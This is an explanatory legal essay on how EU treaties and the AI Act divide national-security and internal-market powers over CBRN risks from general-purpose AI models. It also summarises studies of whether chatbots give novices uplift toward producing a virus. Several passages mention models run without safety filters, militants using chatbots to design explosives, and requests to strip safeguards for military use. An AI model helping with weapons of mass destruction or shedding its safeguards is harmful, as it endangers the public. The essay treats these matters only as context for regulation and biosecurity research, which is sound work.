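# National security limits in the EU treaties and the AI Act's treatment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk

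## EU powers, the AI Act and AI-enabled weapons risk

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It requires companies that provide the most capable AI models to assess and reduce the risk that their models help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has had the power to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026.

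An EU office, rather than a defence ministry or an intelligence service, now supervises how AI companies handle risks related to weapons of mass destruction. This seems odd, because protecting a country from such weapons is a clear case of national security, which "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State" under Article 4(2) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, one of the two treaties on which the EU rests. The AI Act also does not apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. In short, the office has this role because EU lawmakers wrote the companies' duty as a rule about products on the European market. It is harder to say whether the treaties forced them to do this or merely made it convenient.

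### Conferred powers and the bodies that use them

The EU has only the powers that its 27 member states have given it in the treaties, a rule known as conferral. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU acts "only within the limits of the competences conferred upon it" (a competence is a power to act in some field), and the states keep all other powers. Every EU law therefore needs a legal basis, meaning a treaty article that gives the EU power to pass that kind of law. Outside the few fields that belong to it alone, the EU should act only where the states cannot do the job well enough themselves. In every field, it should go no further than its aim requires.

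The limits are a little less strict than this suggests. The Court of Justice has several times recognised powers that no treaty article spells out but that follow from the powers or objectives the treaties contain. EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal, describes these in *Implied powers*.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, checks that governments and companies follow them, and in some fields fines companies directly. The Council consists of one minister from each national government. The European Council, where presidents and prime ministers meet, is a separate body and passes no laws. The European Parliament has at most 750 members plus its president, and voters elect it every five years. A Commission proposal normally becomes law when the Parliament and the Council both agree to it. In the Council, a qualified majority is usually enough, meaning at least 55% of the governments,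 and no fewer than fifteen of them, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A government can therefore be outvoted on a market law and still be bound by it, whereas national security is its sole responsibility and in principle never comes to such a vote. This is a large part of why governments care whether a subject counts as market regulation or national security.

The Court of Justice is the final authority on what EU law means. It can annul a law that has no basis in the treaties.

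EU laws have the same force as national ones, as the Publications Office of the EU explains in *The ABC of EU Law*, and this sets the EU apart from an ordinary international organisation. A regulation, the form that the AI Act takes, applies directly and in the same words in every member state. (A directive, the main alternative, sets a goal and leaves each country to write its own law.)

### The AI Act

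The AI Act is "a product safety legislation at heart", the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, and the Commission did not set out to write a law about weapons. Smuha recounts that when the Commission adopted an AI strategy in 2018, it planned no new regulation. It changed course after its own expert group pointed out gaps in the law, civil society groups demanded binding rules and some companies asked for legal certainty. Smuha identifies two motives for the Act. Existing law did not sufficiently cover some of the harms that AI could do to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and the EU feared that member states would each write their own AI rules and break up the single market. An AI system that meets the common European requirements can circulate across the EU much as a toy or a lift does, and member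 states may not add restrictions unless the Act allows them.

Most of the Act sorts AI by use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. The number of banned practices rose to nine when a ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The second level covers high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring credit or running safety components in critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems (a provider is whoever develops a system or model and puts it on the market) must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and make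 human oversight possible. The third level carries only transparency duties, under which users must be told that a chatbot is a machine and deepfakes must be labelled. The fourth level covers all other uses and carries no new duties.

The AI Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses do not include helping someone build a weapon. Under the risk tiers alone, a company offering a public chatbot would have few obligations to its users beyond telling them they were talking to a machine, even if the chatbot could teach them a great deal of virology.

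The AI Act addresses weapons risk in a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those underneath ChatGPT, can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The 2021 draft did not cover them. Legislators added the chapter during the negotiations, after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 had made the omission hard to defend. All providers of such models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Providers whose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, must also test their models, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission counts CBRN incidents among those risks, along with loss of control, cyber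 offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The Act has come into effect in pieces:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission publishes its proposal |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a compromise |
| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and Council sign the Act |
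| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| 27 July 2026 | An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply, in two steps |

Model providers had duties for a year before anyone could enforce them. The Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from August 2026, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. On 24 August, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's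 first requests for information*.

The Omnibus has postponed the high-risk rules, which were the centre of the original proposal. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes this to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. But the chapter that legislators added last, which reaches furthest into security, already applies.

### Why biology gets most of the attention

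The four kinds of CBRN weapon pose very different problems. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which states guard and advice cannot replace. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and that material is also hard to obtain. Terrorists have already used chemical weapons. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The Irish Times reported in *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that people who work on biological risk still cite the cult as the kind of group that AI tools might help.

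Biology worries specialists more, partly because a contagious pathogen spreads by itself, so a small attack can cause widespread harm. Dangerous biological knowledge is also unusually hard to separate from useful knowledge. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, told The Irish Times that the information needed to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. A developer that removed biological knowledge from its model to reduce the danger would also make the model unable to help with drug discovery.

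Violent groups are known to use chatbots. In July 2026, University of Cambridge researchers described how Boko Haram militants had used several of the best-known ones, including to design explosive devices. These are conventional weapons, so the case is evidence of demand for such help more than of any CBRN capability.

### How much models help

The technical term for the worry is uplift, the extra ability that a person gains from a model compared with what they could do using other sources, such as the internet. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who has the textbook. Researchers concentrate on non-experts, and the open question is whether written advice can replace tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up at the laboratory bench.

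*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this, a randomised trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had access to a working biology laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes. Everyone received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, but no help with the science. Half the participants then worked with only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

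The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with models achieved (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant.

This result is somewhat reassuring, but the trial could not detect much. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and few people in either group finished. By their own calculation, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval runs from a quarter of the success rate without models to 2.6 times that rate. Other results suggest that models helped somewhat. People with models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of significance) and got further in 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on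 a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, interprets the trial in much the same way. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Some people took the result as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier, others as proof that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. To find out, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), who work with the biosecurity group SecureBio, analysed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks with the think tank RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked at a step that requires no manual skill, choosing the right DNA pieces from a supplied set. In the original analysis, 56 participants in the model group got this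 right and only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that the rest lacked manual skill. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues counted only those who had used the right pieces with a suitable method, they found that 29 had been in a position to succeed. The 12 who completed the task were 41% of that group, a reasonable rate for beginners. The researchers caution that nobody can know how the others would have fared with better advice.

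They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. That is reasonable, but it is still only a prediction. Their SecureBio colleagues Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

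*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, includes a 2026 study in which novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate on eight sets of digital tasks than novices with only the internet. Accuracy on digital tasks does not show that someone could produce a pathogen in a laboratory, and the 2025 trial is the best available reason not to treat the two as the same.

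Developers publish thinner evidence about their own newer models. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the American AI company Reflection described a trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, some using its model Beam and others using Kimi K3, a Chinese competitor. Reflection graded the plans against 14 indicators, and no one did any laboratory work. It concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but conceded that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. Those limitations support a weaker conclusion, that the trial could not show any uplift. The comparison also mainly tests whether Beam adds to what Kimi K3 already offers, which matters more for Reflection's decision to release Beam than for a regulator who wants to know how dangerous both models are.

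According to enikos.gr's summary of a *New York Times* analysis, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the net effect of current chatbots on today's biosecurity risk relatively limited and worries more about newer models that developers train directly on genetic data. According to the same summary, Anthropic blocked several attempts by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons, and some suspicious requests apparently came from state laboratories abroad. None of the trials above measured how much a model helps state scientists, who are not novices. For novices, a laboratory trial with 2026 models is still missing, though Reflection says it has begun such trials for its more capable models.

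## National security: the treaty reserve and the AI Act's exclusion

If a group used a chatbot to prepare a biological attack, national police and intelligence services would have to stop it. The EU has some say over police work but very little over intelligence, because the treaties leave national security to each government. Whether this also exempts the company behind the chatbot from EU law depends on what "national security" means and on who is acting. The AI Act has its own exclusion for military, defence and national security purposes, which is worded more clearly for AI systems than for the models they are built on.

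### What the treaties reserve

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU to respect its members' essential state functions, including protecting their territory, maintaining law and order and safeguarding national security. The EU shares power with the states over criminal justice and police cooperation, even though law and order is on that list. National security is the only function the article describes as remaining each state's sole responsibility. The article does not define national security or exempt any specific industry or product from EU law.

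Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the other founding treaty, is more specific. It lets a government withhold information whose disclosure it considers harmful to its essential security interests. It also lets a government take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in arms production and trade, as long as the measures do not distort competition in products that are not specifically military.

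Governments rely on the arms rule to award defence contracts without the usual competition. When Belgium did this for a 20-year partnership, the German manufacturer Heckler & Koch argued in court that the deal covered activities that were not strictly military and served industrial interests more than security. Belgium's State Council confirmed that governments have wide discretion under the article, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Belgian State Council confirms wide discretion under Article 346 TFEU*.

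The rule on information matters more for AI models. If a national intelligence service tested a model for its ability to help with biological weapons and classified the results, the AI Office could not make that government hand them over. But the rule protects governments, not the companies the AI Office supervises, so a company could not use Article 346 to withhold its own test results. It is unclear what should happen if the company holds a copy of the government's results. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) described a compromise for a similar conflict in a press release on public contracts. A company that a government excludes from a contract on national security grounds must learn at least the substance of the decision, but it does not receive classified information.

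### How the Court of Justice defines national security

The leading case is the CJEU's *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (October 2020). French and Belgian law required telephone and internet companies to store users' traffic and location data, which show who contacted whom, when and from where. An EU directive on privacy in electronic communications protects such data. Several governments argued that the directive could not apply because the storage served national security, which Article 4(2) left to them.

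The Court disagreed. It held that governments may define their own security interests, but that a measure does not fall outside EU law merely because its purpose is national security. Because the directive regulates what communications companies do with data, it covers any national law that requires them to store data, whatever the law's purpose. When a state intercepts communications itself, without imposing any duty on a company, national law governs the interception instead of the directive, though the state must still respect the European Convention on Human Rights.

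The judgment also contains the Court's first definition of national security. Each state's responsibility for national security corresponds to the interest in protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. It includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, particularly those that directly threaten society, the population or the state itself, such as terrorism.

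The Court ranks public security below national security. It wrote that threats to national security differ in their "nature and particular seriousness" from the general risk that tensions or disturbances will arise, even serious ones. If a country faces a serious threat to its national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, its authorities may order companies to store everyone's data for a limited period. A court or an independent body must be able to check that the threat exists. Governments may not order the same thing to fight serious crime or protect public security. SCL's *Court of Justice confirms EU law prevents general and indiscriminate retention* reports that the Court kept to this distinction in a later German case.

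A similar test may soon apply to restrictions on technology. In 2022 the Estonian telecoms company Elisa Eesti applied for permission to use equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei in its networks. In March 2026 Advocate General Ćapeta, who advises the Court, concluded that governments may exclude equipment because its manufacturer poses a risk to national security, but that such measures must be proportionate under EU law, according to the CJEU's press summary, *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026). She drew on the data storage cases, according to *Considerations for the restriction of technology on national security*, a commentary by the law firm COBALT. A government would have to identify a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat in each case, and might have to compensate companies if the burden on them was disproportionate. The opinion does not bind the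 Court, but if the Court follows it, a government that bans a foreign AI model because of weapons risk will probably have to meet the same standard.

### Where AI-assisted bioterrorism falls

A biological attack seems clearly to be a matter of national security. The Court gives terrorism as an example of a national security threat, and a deliberate epidemic would directly threaten the population. Nobody seriously disputes that national authorities are responsible for investigating a particular plot.

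The AI Act's duties apply much earlier. A company that tests whether its model helps novices grow a virus is reducing the chance that some unknown user will one day misuse it, rather than responding to a plot. This chance of misuse resembles the "general risk" that the Court associated with public security.

The comparison is imperfect because EU law describes public security in much the same terms as national security. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) quotes a 2018 EU regulation that includes threats to "the survival of the population" among threats to public security. A deliberate epidemic would meet the definitions of both a public and a national security threat. Vogiatzoglou interprets the Court's test as partly about time, so that national security threats are severe and present or foreseeable, while public security risks are general and permanent. She doubts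 that anyone could apply this test when a company puts an AI system on the market, because nobody knows then which threats will materialise.

Her interpretation puts more weight on time than the judgment does. When the Court distinguished the two kinds of threat, it mentioned only their nature and seriousness. The requirement that a threat be present or foreseeable comes in the next paragraph, as a condition for ordering companies to store data. If seriousness is what counts, a CBRN risk of mass death could belong to national security even without a plot or a suspect. This is probably the best argument for leaving CBRN risk entirely to national governments.

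I find two points against it stronger, although neither is conclusive. First, the Court's definition concerns the prevention and punishment of activities that could destabilise a country, and selling a general-purpose chatbot is not such an activity. Second, the Court was deciding how much intrusion on people's rights a threat could justify, not dividing subjects between the EU and its members. The EU already has laws on terrorism and cyberattacks, as Vogiatzoglou notes, even though both can affect national security.

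AI-assisted bioterrorism therefore falls under both national and EU powers. National authorities look for the terrorists, while EU law can regulate what companies sell. *La Quadrature du Net* supports only part of this. It shows that EU law on private companies continues to apply when a government invokes national security, but not that the EU had the power to pass a particular law. For the AI Act, that power depends mainly on Article 114 TFEU, the treaty article on the internal market.

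### The exclusion clause by clause

Article 2(3) of the AI Act consists of three sentences, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces along with the recitals that explain them. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law. They do not bind anyone by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.)

Under the opening sentence of Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law and does not "in any event" affect the member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity a state entrusts with national security tasks.

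The Act's main exclusion covers an AI system "where and in so far" as someone markets it, puts it into service or uses it only for military, defence or national security purposes. It does not matter whether anyone has modified the system or, again, what type of entity is involved. The last sentence extends the exclusion to systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes, such as an analysis service that an allied army runs from another continent for a European army.

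The exclusion covers only systems marketed or used "exclusively" for the excluded purposes. If a provider markets a system for an excluded purpose and also for another one, the system comes under the Act and the provider must make it comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*). Law enforcement counts as another purpose, and the Act defines it to include preventing threats to public security. The legislators therefore relied on the Court's distinction between national and public security. The distinction is awkward in practice, because a counter-terrorism police unit and a domestic intelligence agency could use the same software on the same suspect, and only the police would have to follow the Act.

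The words "where and in so far" tie the exclusion to what people do with a system. A ministry that uses a civilian product for defence is outside the Act for that use, but the product's provider must still comply. If someone uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police purposes, even temporarily, the system comes under the Act, and that user must ensure that it complies.

The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" means that the exclusion also covers private contractors. A company that runs a surveillance system only for an intelligence agency is in the same position as the agency. Most of the legal dispute concerns this phrase.

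Recital 24 justifies the exclusion separately for military and defence purposes and for national security, so a reader can doubt one justification and accept the other. For military and defence purposes, it cites Article 4(2) and the special features of national and common EU defence policy. These policies are subject to public international law, which the legislators considered a better framework for regulating the use of lethal force. For national security, it cites Article 4(2), the operational needs of the agencies and the national rules that already apply to them.

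The Act does not define national security, but the European Commission defines it in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The Commission approved a draft of the guidelines on 4 February 2025 and said they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator for telecoms and energy networks, dates the full set of translations to 29 July 2025 in *Prohibited practices*.

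The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission accepts that only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively. The definition in *La Quadrature du Net* therefore takes precedence. The guidelines also explain the Act's bans on certain uses of AI, so they are of limited help with general-purpose models.

### How the exclusion grew

The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only military AI. Its Recital 12 was narrower, covering military uses that fell under the exclusive remit of the EU's common foreign and security policy. The national security exclusion originated in the Council, where Slovenia, as chair in the second half of 2021, circulated a compromise text that excluded systems for "military or national security purposes" and cited Article 4(2) as the reason. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), sets out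 both versions.

| Version | Excluded purposes | What has to be exclusively for those purposes | Type of entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Military | Development or use | Not mentioned |
| Slovenian text, late 2021 | Military, national security | Development or use | Not mentioned |
| Final Act, 2024 | Military, defence, national security | Placing on the market, putting into service or use | Irrelevant |

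The two early versions of the exclusion depended on what a system was *developed* for. ECNL complained that this left it unclear whether the Act covered a company that built a military product on its own initiative, hoping to sell it to governments. The final version resolves the question in the company's favour by looking at the purpose for which it markets the product, regardless of whether the company is private.

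Vogiatzoglou traces the phrase about the type of entity to the Council's 2021 position on the ePrivacy Regulation, a proposed replacement for the directive at issue in *La Quadrature du Net*. Governments had lost their argument in that case in October 2020 and tried to write a broader exception into the next law. An almost identical exception appeared in the AI Act during the last stage of negotiations.

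Torregrosa Basco (2026) gives a different account in *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War*, a report for Finabel, an organisation of European land force commanders. She writes that several governments raised last-minute objections because they feared the restrictions would make European companies less competitive. The two accounts can both be true, since a government can want freedom for both its intelligence agencies and its arms industry. But the concern about competitiveness has little to do with Article 4(2).

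### Systems and models

The main exclusion in Article 2(3) covers "AI systems", but the Act's CBRN duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models. A system is something people can use, such as a chatbot, and the model is the component inside it that generates the answers. On a literal reading, a general-purpose model would still be covered by the Act even if its provider sold it only to an army.

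This might be an oversight, but the rest of Article 2 gives some reason to doubt that. The exclusions for scientific research and for testing products before they reach the market both mention "AI systems or AI models". Early versions of these exclusions in the Slovenian text referred only to systems, so legislators added "AI models" to them at some point after 2021 but did not add it to the military exclusion. Similarly, Recital 25, on research, mentions models, and Recital 24 does not.

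There is a sensible reason for leaving models out of the exclusion. By definition, a general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, so it is hard to say that anyone markets it exclusively for war. The military purpose usually appears later, when someone builds a targeting or intelligence system on the model, and excluding that system would then be enough.

The opening sentence of Article 2(3), however, covers the whole Act, including the chapter on models. A state could therefore object to a duty on a model provider if it affected the state's powers over national security. But the sentence protects the powers of states and does not exempt any product. Under *La Quadrature du Net*, a duty on a private company does not interfere with those powers merely because national security is involved. A defence contractor would have to show that the Act's duties interfered with work the state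 had entrusted to it.

### The exclusion in practice

In the most common case, a company sells a general-purpose model to both the public and a defence ministry. The company must meet all of the Act's duties for that model, including those on CBRN risk, but the ministry's own use is outside the Act.

The exclusion is harder to apply if a ministry wants a special version of a model. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) reports that the Pentagon pressed the American AI company Anthropic to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and that Anthropic resisted. A European ministry could make a similar request, or its biodefence unit could ask for a model without the usual filters on dangerous biology. A system that served only that unit would be outside the Act. But the underlying model would still be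 on the market, and Article 2(3) does not settle whether the company's risk assessment has to cover the unfiltered version, including the chance that someone steals it.

The gap between systems and models matters most when a company trains a model only for a ministry. Any system the ministry runs on that model is outside the Act. The literal wording suggests that the CBRN duties apply to the model itself, but I expect the opening sentence of Article 2(3) would prevail in practice. A company that trains a model for classified defence work is close to being an entity that the state has entrusted with a national security task. The AI Office would also have to demand documents about that work, and the ministry would object under Article 4(2) and Article 346.

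This case may remain rare. Vogiatzoglou notes that security agencies may lack the money and capacity to develop such systems without industry. Noah Greene, who criticises the Act from a military perspective, observes that commercial providers usually develop useful AI first and the military adopts it later (Greene (2024), in *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe*).

A state biodefence laboratory might buy a commercial model and train it further on pathogen data. The company that made the original model still has its duties under the Act. The laboratory's work is outside the Act if it serves only defence or national security, because that exclusion applies "with or without modification". If the laboratory's only purpose is scientific research, the research exclusion, which does cover models, may also apply.

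Most such laboratories probably also do some civilian work, such as vaccine research or outbreak monitoring. The national security exclusion does not cover a laboratory's use of its system for public health. How much this matters depends on the rest of the Act. An in-house tool for researchers might not be a high-risk system, and a laboratory that never supplies its adapted model to others would have a good argument that it has not placed the model on the market. As a result, some of the AI models with the most dangerous biological knowledge could be in government laboratories, where only national authorities would supervise them.

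A military tool comes under the Act when a company puts it on the civilian market. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, expect that most repurposed military tools would count as high-risk and need a CE marking, the label that shows a product meets EU requirements. They ask whether anything guarantees this. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, so companies currently have even fewer requirements to meet.

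Critics told Besliu that checking a military tool when it enters the civilian market comes too late. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argued that by then regulators cannot fully examine how the developers collected data or trained the system. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards, which he called "de facto mandatory". Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX remained sceptical, because military systems change constantly and someone would have to keep monitoring them.

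Armies do test what they buy, as Gambula says, but they test whether a system works for them, not whether it is safe to sell to the public. Besliu found that no EU institution tracks AI systems after they stop receiving money from the European Defence Fund, the EU's defence research programme.

The Act has a further gap on CBRN risk. A narrow tool for designing or analysing biological agents may not be a general-purpose model, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include helping to build a weapon. If a company moved such a tool from defence to the civilian market, the Act would apply to it but might impose few duties.

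### The dispute over the exclusion

Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion contradicts the Court's case law. In her account, security exceptions from EU law must be interpreted strictly, and *La Quadrature du Net* limits the national security exception to purely governmental activity. Article 2(3) applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so it covers private companies that the judgment would have kept under EU law. She considers the case law part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above a regulation such as the AI Act. A future ruling could therefore bring the Act into line with the case law.

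The best argument for reading the AI Act's exclusion broadly comes from the 2020 judgment in *La Quadrature du Net* itself. In 2006 the Court had ruled that an older data protection directive did not cover the transfer of airline passengers' data to a foreign government for counter-terrorism. The governments took a similar position in 2020, and the Court had to explain why it would not follow its earlier ruling. It said that the older directive excluded security-related processing "regardless of the person carrying out those operations", while the directive in the 2020 case required a distinction between the state and private companies. The Court thus accepted that an exclusion with broader wording reaches further. The AI Act uses almost the same broad wording as the older directive, and legislators are normally free to leave something out of a law.

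I think this reply defeats the claim that Article 2(3) is invalid, insofar as the claim relies on *La Quadrature du Net*. Most of what Vogiatzoglou cites from the judgment concerns the meaning of one directive, and legislators can write the next law differently. The reply is weaker against her point about strict interpretation. The Court has never ruled on how much the EU may exclude in the name of national security, and it has not been deferential to governments on such matters. If a case reaches the Court, the judges are more likely to read "exclusively" narrowly than to strike the clause down.

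Her practical point still holds as well. EU data protection law has its own scope, so a security agency that relies on personal data from private companies may still have to deal with that law. Some scholars want to go further and bring the agencies themselves under EU law. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* proposes asking whose data is at stake instead of who is processing it.

Constantino and van der Linden argue from *La Quadrature du Net* that the treaty does not require the AI Act to exempt national security at all. They are probably right about private suppliers, since the Court lets EU law regulate companies that act on a government's orders. Their claim is much more doubtful for an intelligence agency that builds and runs its own software, because the judgment left a state's direct measures mostly to national law. The treaty therefore probably explains the core of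 the exclusion, but extending the exclusion to private companies looks more like a political choice.

Civil society groups objected to the exclusion while the Council was still negotiating. ECNL warned in a paper endorsed by EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and several other organisations that governments could bring back banned practices by calling them national security. It cited Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, which was nominally for national security but which governments allegedly also used for law enforcement and abused. ECNL concluded that nobody can define in advance a technology that serves only national security. It proposed limiting the military exclusion to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy, and applying any national security exemption without prejudice to EU law.

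One reply to critics of the exclusion is that national law already covers intelligence agencies. Constantino and van der Linden describe the Dutch intelligence law of 2017, which sets requirements for accuracy, data quality and trustworthy algorithms that resemble those in the AI Act. They consider this insufficient because other member states may have weaker laws or a record of abuse. Vogiatzoglou adds that all member states remain bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exclusion for national security. She also suspects that governments will use the exclusion less than critics fear, because governments depend on companies that also want to sell to other customers.

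ECNL's criticism is persuasive for surveillance, where the state is the likely abuser. It applies less directly to weapons risk from commercial models, because the main concern there is a private user, and a government cannot take a public chatbot out of the Act by calling it a security matter. The criticism applies more directly to state laboratories.

Critics on the defence side think the Act covers too much. Greene accepts that it does not regulate armies directly, but argues that it will affect them because they depend on commercial AI. He mentions Palantir, an American company that refined language models for military customers and, in his view, could not have done so without earlier civilian models. He writes that large AI companies can afford lawyers to deal with the uncertainty, but smaller ones may not be able to. Vogiatzoglou, who has very different sympathies, describes a similar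 burden, arguing that companies that supply both public and national security customers will have to develop at least two versions of a system.

Recital 24 addresses part of this complaint. An army may use any civilian system for defence without applying the Act, and a start-up that sells only to ministries is also outside it. Greene's complaint therefore best fits smaller companies that sell to both civilian and defence customers, which the high-risk rules would have affected had the EU not postponed them. The CBRN duties cover only the most capable models, whose developers are mostly large. Greene made this prediction before the Act entered into force and gave no data on delayed or abandoned projects.

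His proposed remedy shows how much room the exclusion leaves. He suggests that governments bring private companies into national defence research from the start, partly because this could help them get around the Act's controls. Torregrosa Basco instead wants the EU to regulate military AI. She concedes that a comprehensive law on its use would probably need a treaty change, but argues that the EU's existing powers over research, trade and the internal market could cover the development and sale of military and dual-use AI.

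## The internal market as a legal basis for security rules

Article 114 TFEU lets the EU bring national laws closer together to help "the establishment and functioning of the internal market", the area in which goods, people, services and capital move freely. The article does not mention weapons. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114, though a separate treaty article on data protection supports its limits on how police use biometrics. A government outvoted on an Article 114 law can only argue in court that the law was not really about the market. Governments that had opposed the law in question brought the cases that led to two of the most important rulings on the article's limits, one on tobacco advertising and one on firearms.

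### Obstacles to trade

An Article 114 law must deal with an obstacle to trade between member states. *Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2019), the CJEU's firearms judgment, sets out the conditions. Differences between national rules justify such a law only if they obstruct free movement, for example because a product that is legal in one country cannot be sold in another. The EU may also act before any obstacle exists, but only if one is likely to appear and the law is designed to prevent it.

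If Germany required every chatbot to pass a test in a state laboratory before release, while France accepted the company's own tests, a French company that had run only its own tests could sell in France but not in Germany. The EU could then use Article 114 to replace both rules with a common one. If the two countries required the same tests in different words, the EU would have no trade barrier to remove under Article 114.

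The tobacco advertising case shows the limits of the EU's power to legislate for the internal market. In 1998 the EU banned almost all advertising and sponsorship of tobacco products, and Germany asked the Court of Justice to annul the directive. The Court did so in October 2000 because the treaty's market articles did not give the EU the power to pass it (*The Court Annuls the Directive on the Advertising and Sponsorship of Tobacco*, 2000). It held that the internal market article does not give the EU a general power to regulate the internal market, because that reading would contradict both the article's wording and the principle of conferral (Court of Justice, 2000).

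Parts of the ban did help trade. A magazine with cigarette advertisements might be legal in one country and illegal in the next, so a common rule would let magazines circulate. But the directive also banned advertising on ashtrays and parasols in cafés, which did not help trade in those products. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Annulment of the Tobacco Advertising Directive*, a partial ban covering the press and sports events would have been within the EU's power. *Scope of EC Harmonising Powers Revisited* concludes from the case that any harmonising law must have a positive effect on trade between states. The EU passed a narrower ban, Germany sued again, and in 2006 the Court upheld it.

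### Why a security aim is allowed

Countries often have different product rules because they disagree about safety. If the EU could not use Article 114 for laws that aim at safety, it could harmonise very little.

The firearms case tested this on a measure whose aim was much closer to national security. In 1991, when the EU was about to abolish checks at its internal borders, it set minimum rules on who could acquire and possess civilian firearms. After the terrorist attacks in Paris and Copenhagen, it used Article 114 to tighten them (Kirst, 2020). The 2017 directive added certain semi-automatic weapons to the prohibited category. The Czech Republic, supported by Hungary and Poland, asked the Court to annul the directive.

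The Czech government argued that the new directive was only about terrorism and crime, and that the Commission's explanation for it identified no obstacles to trade. It pointed out that Article 84 TFEU excludes harmonisation of national laws on crime prevention, and that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the states. Hungary added that if the EU could amend an old market law for a new purpose, it could get around the voting rules the treaties set for that purpose. Poland argued that a ban on selling something cannot help trade in it.

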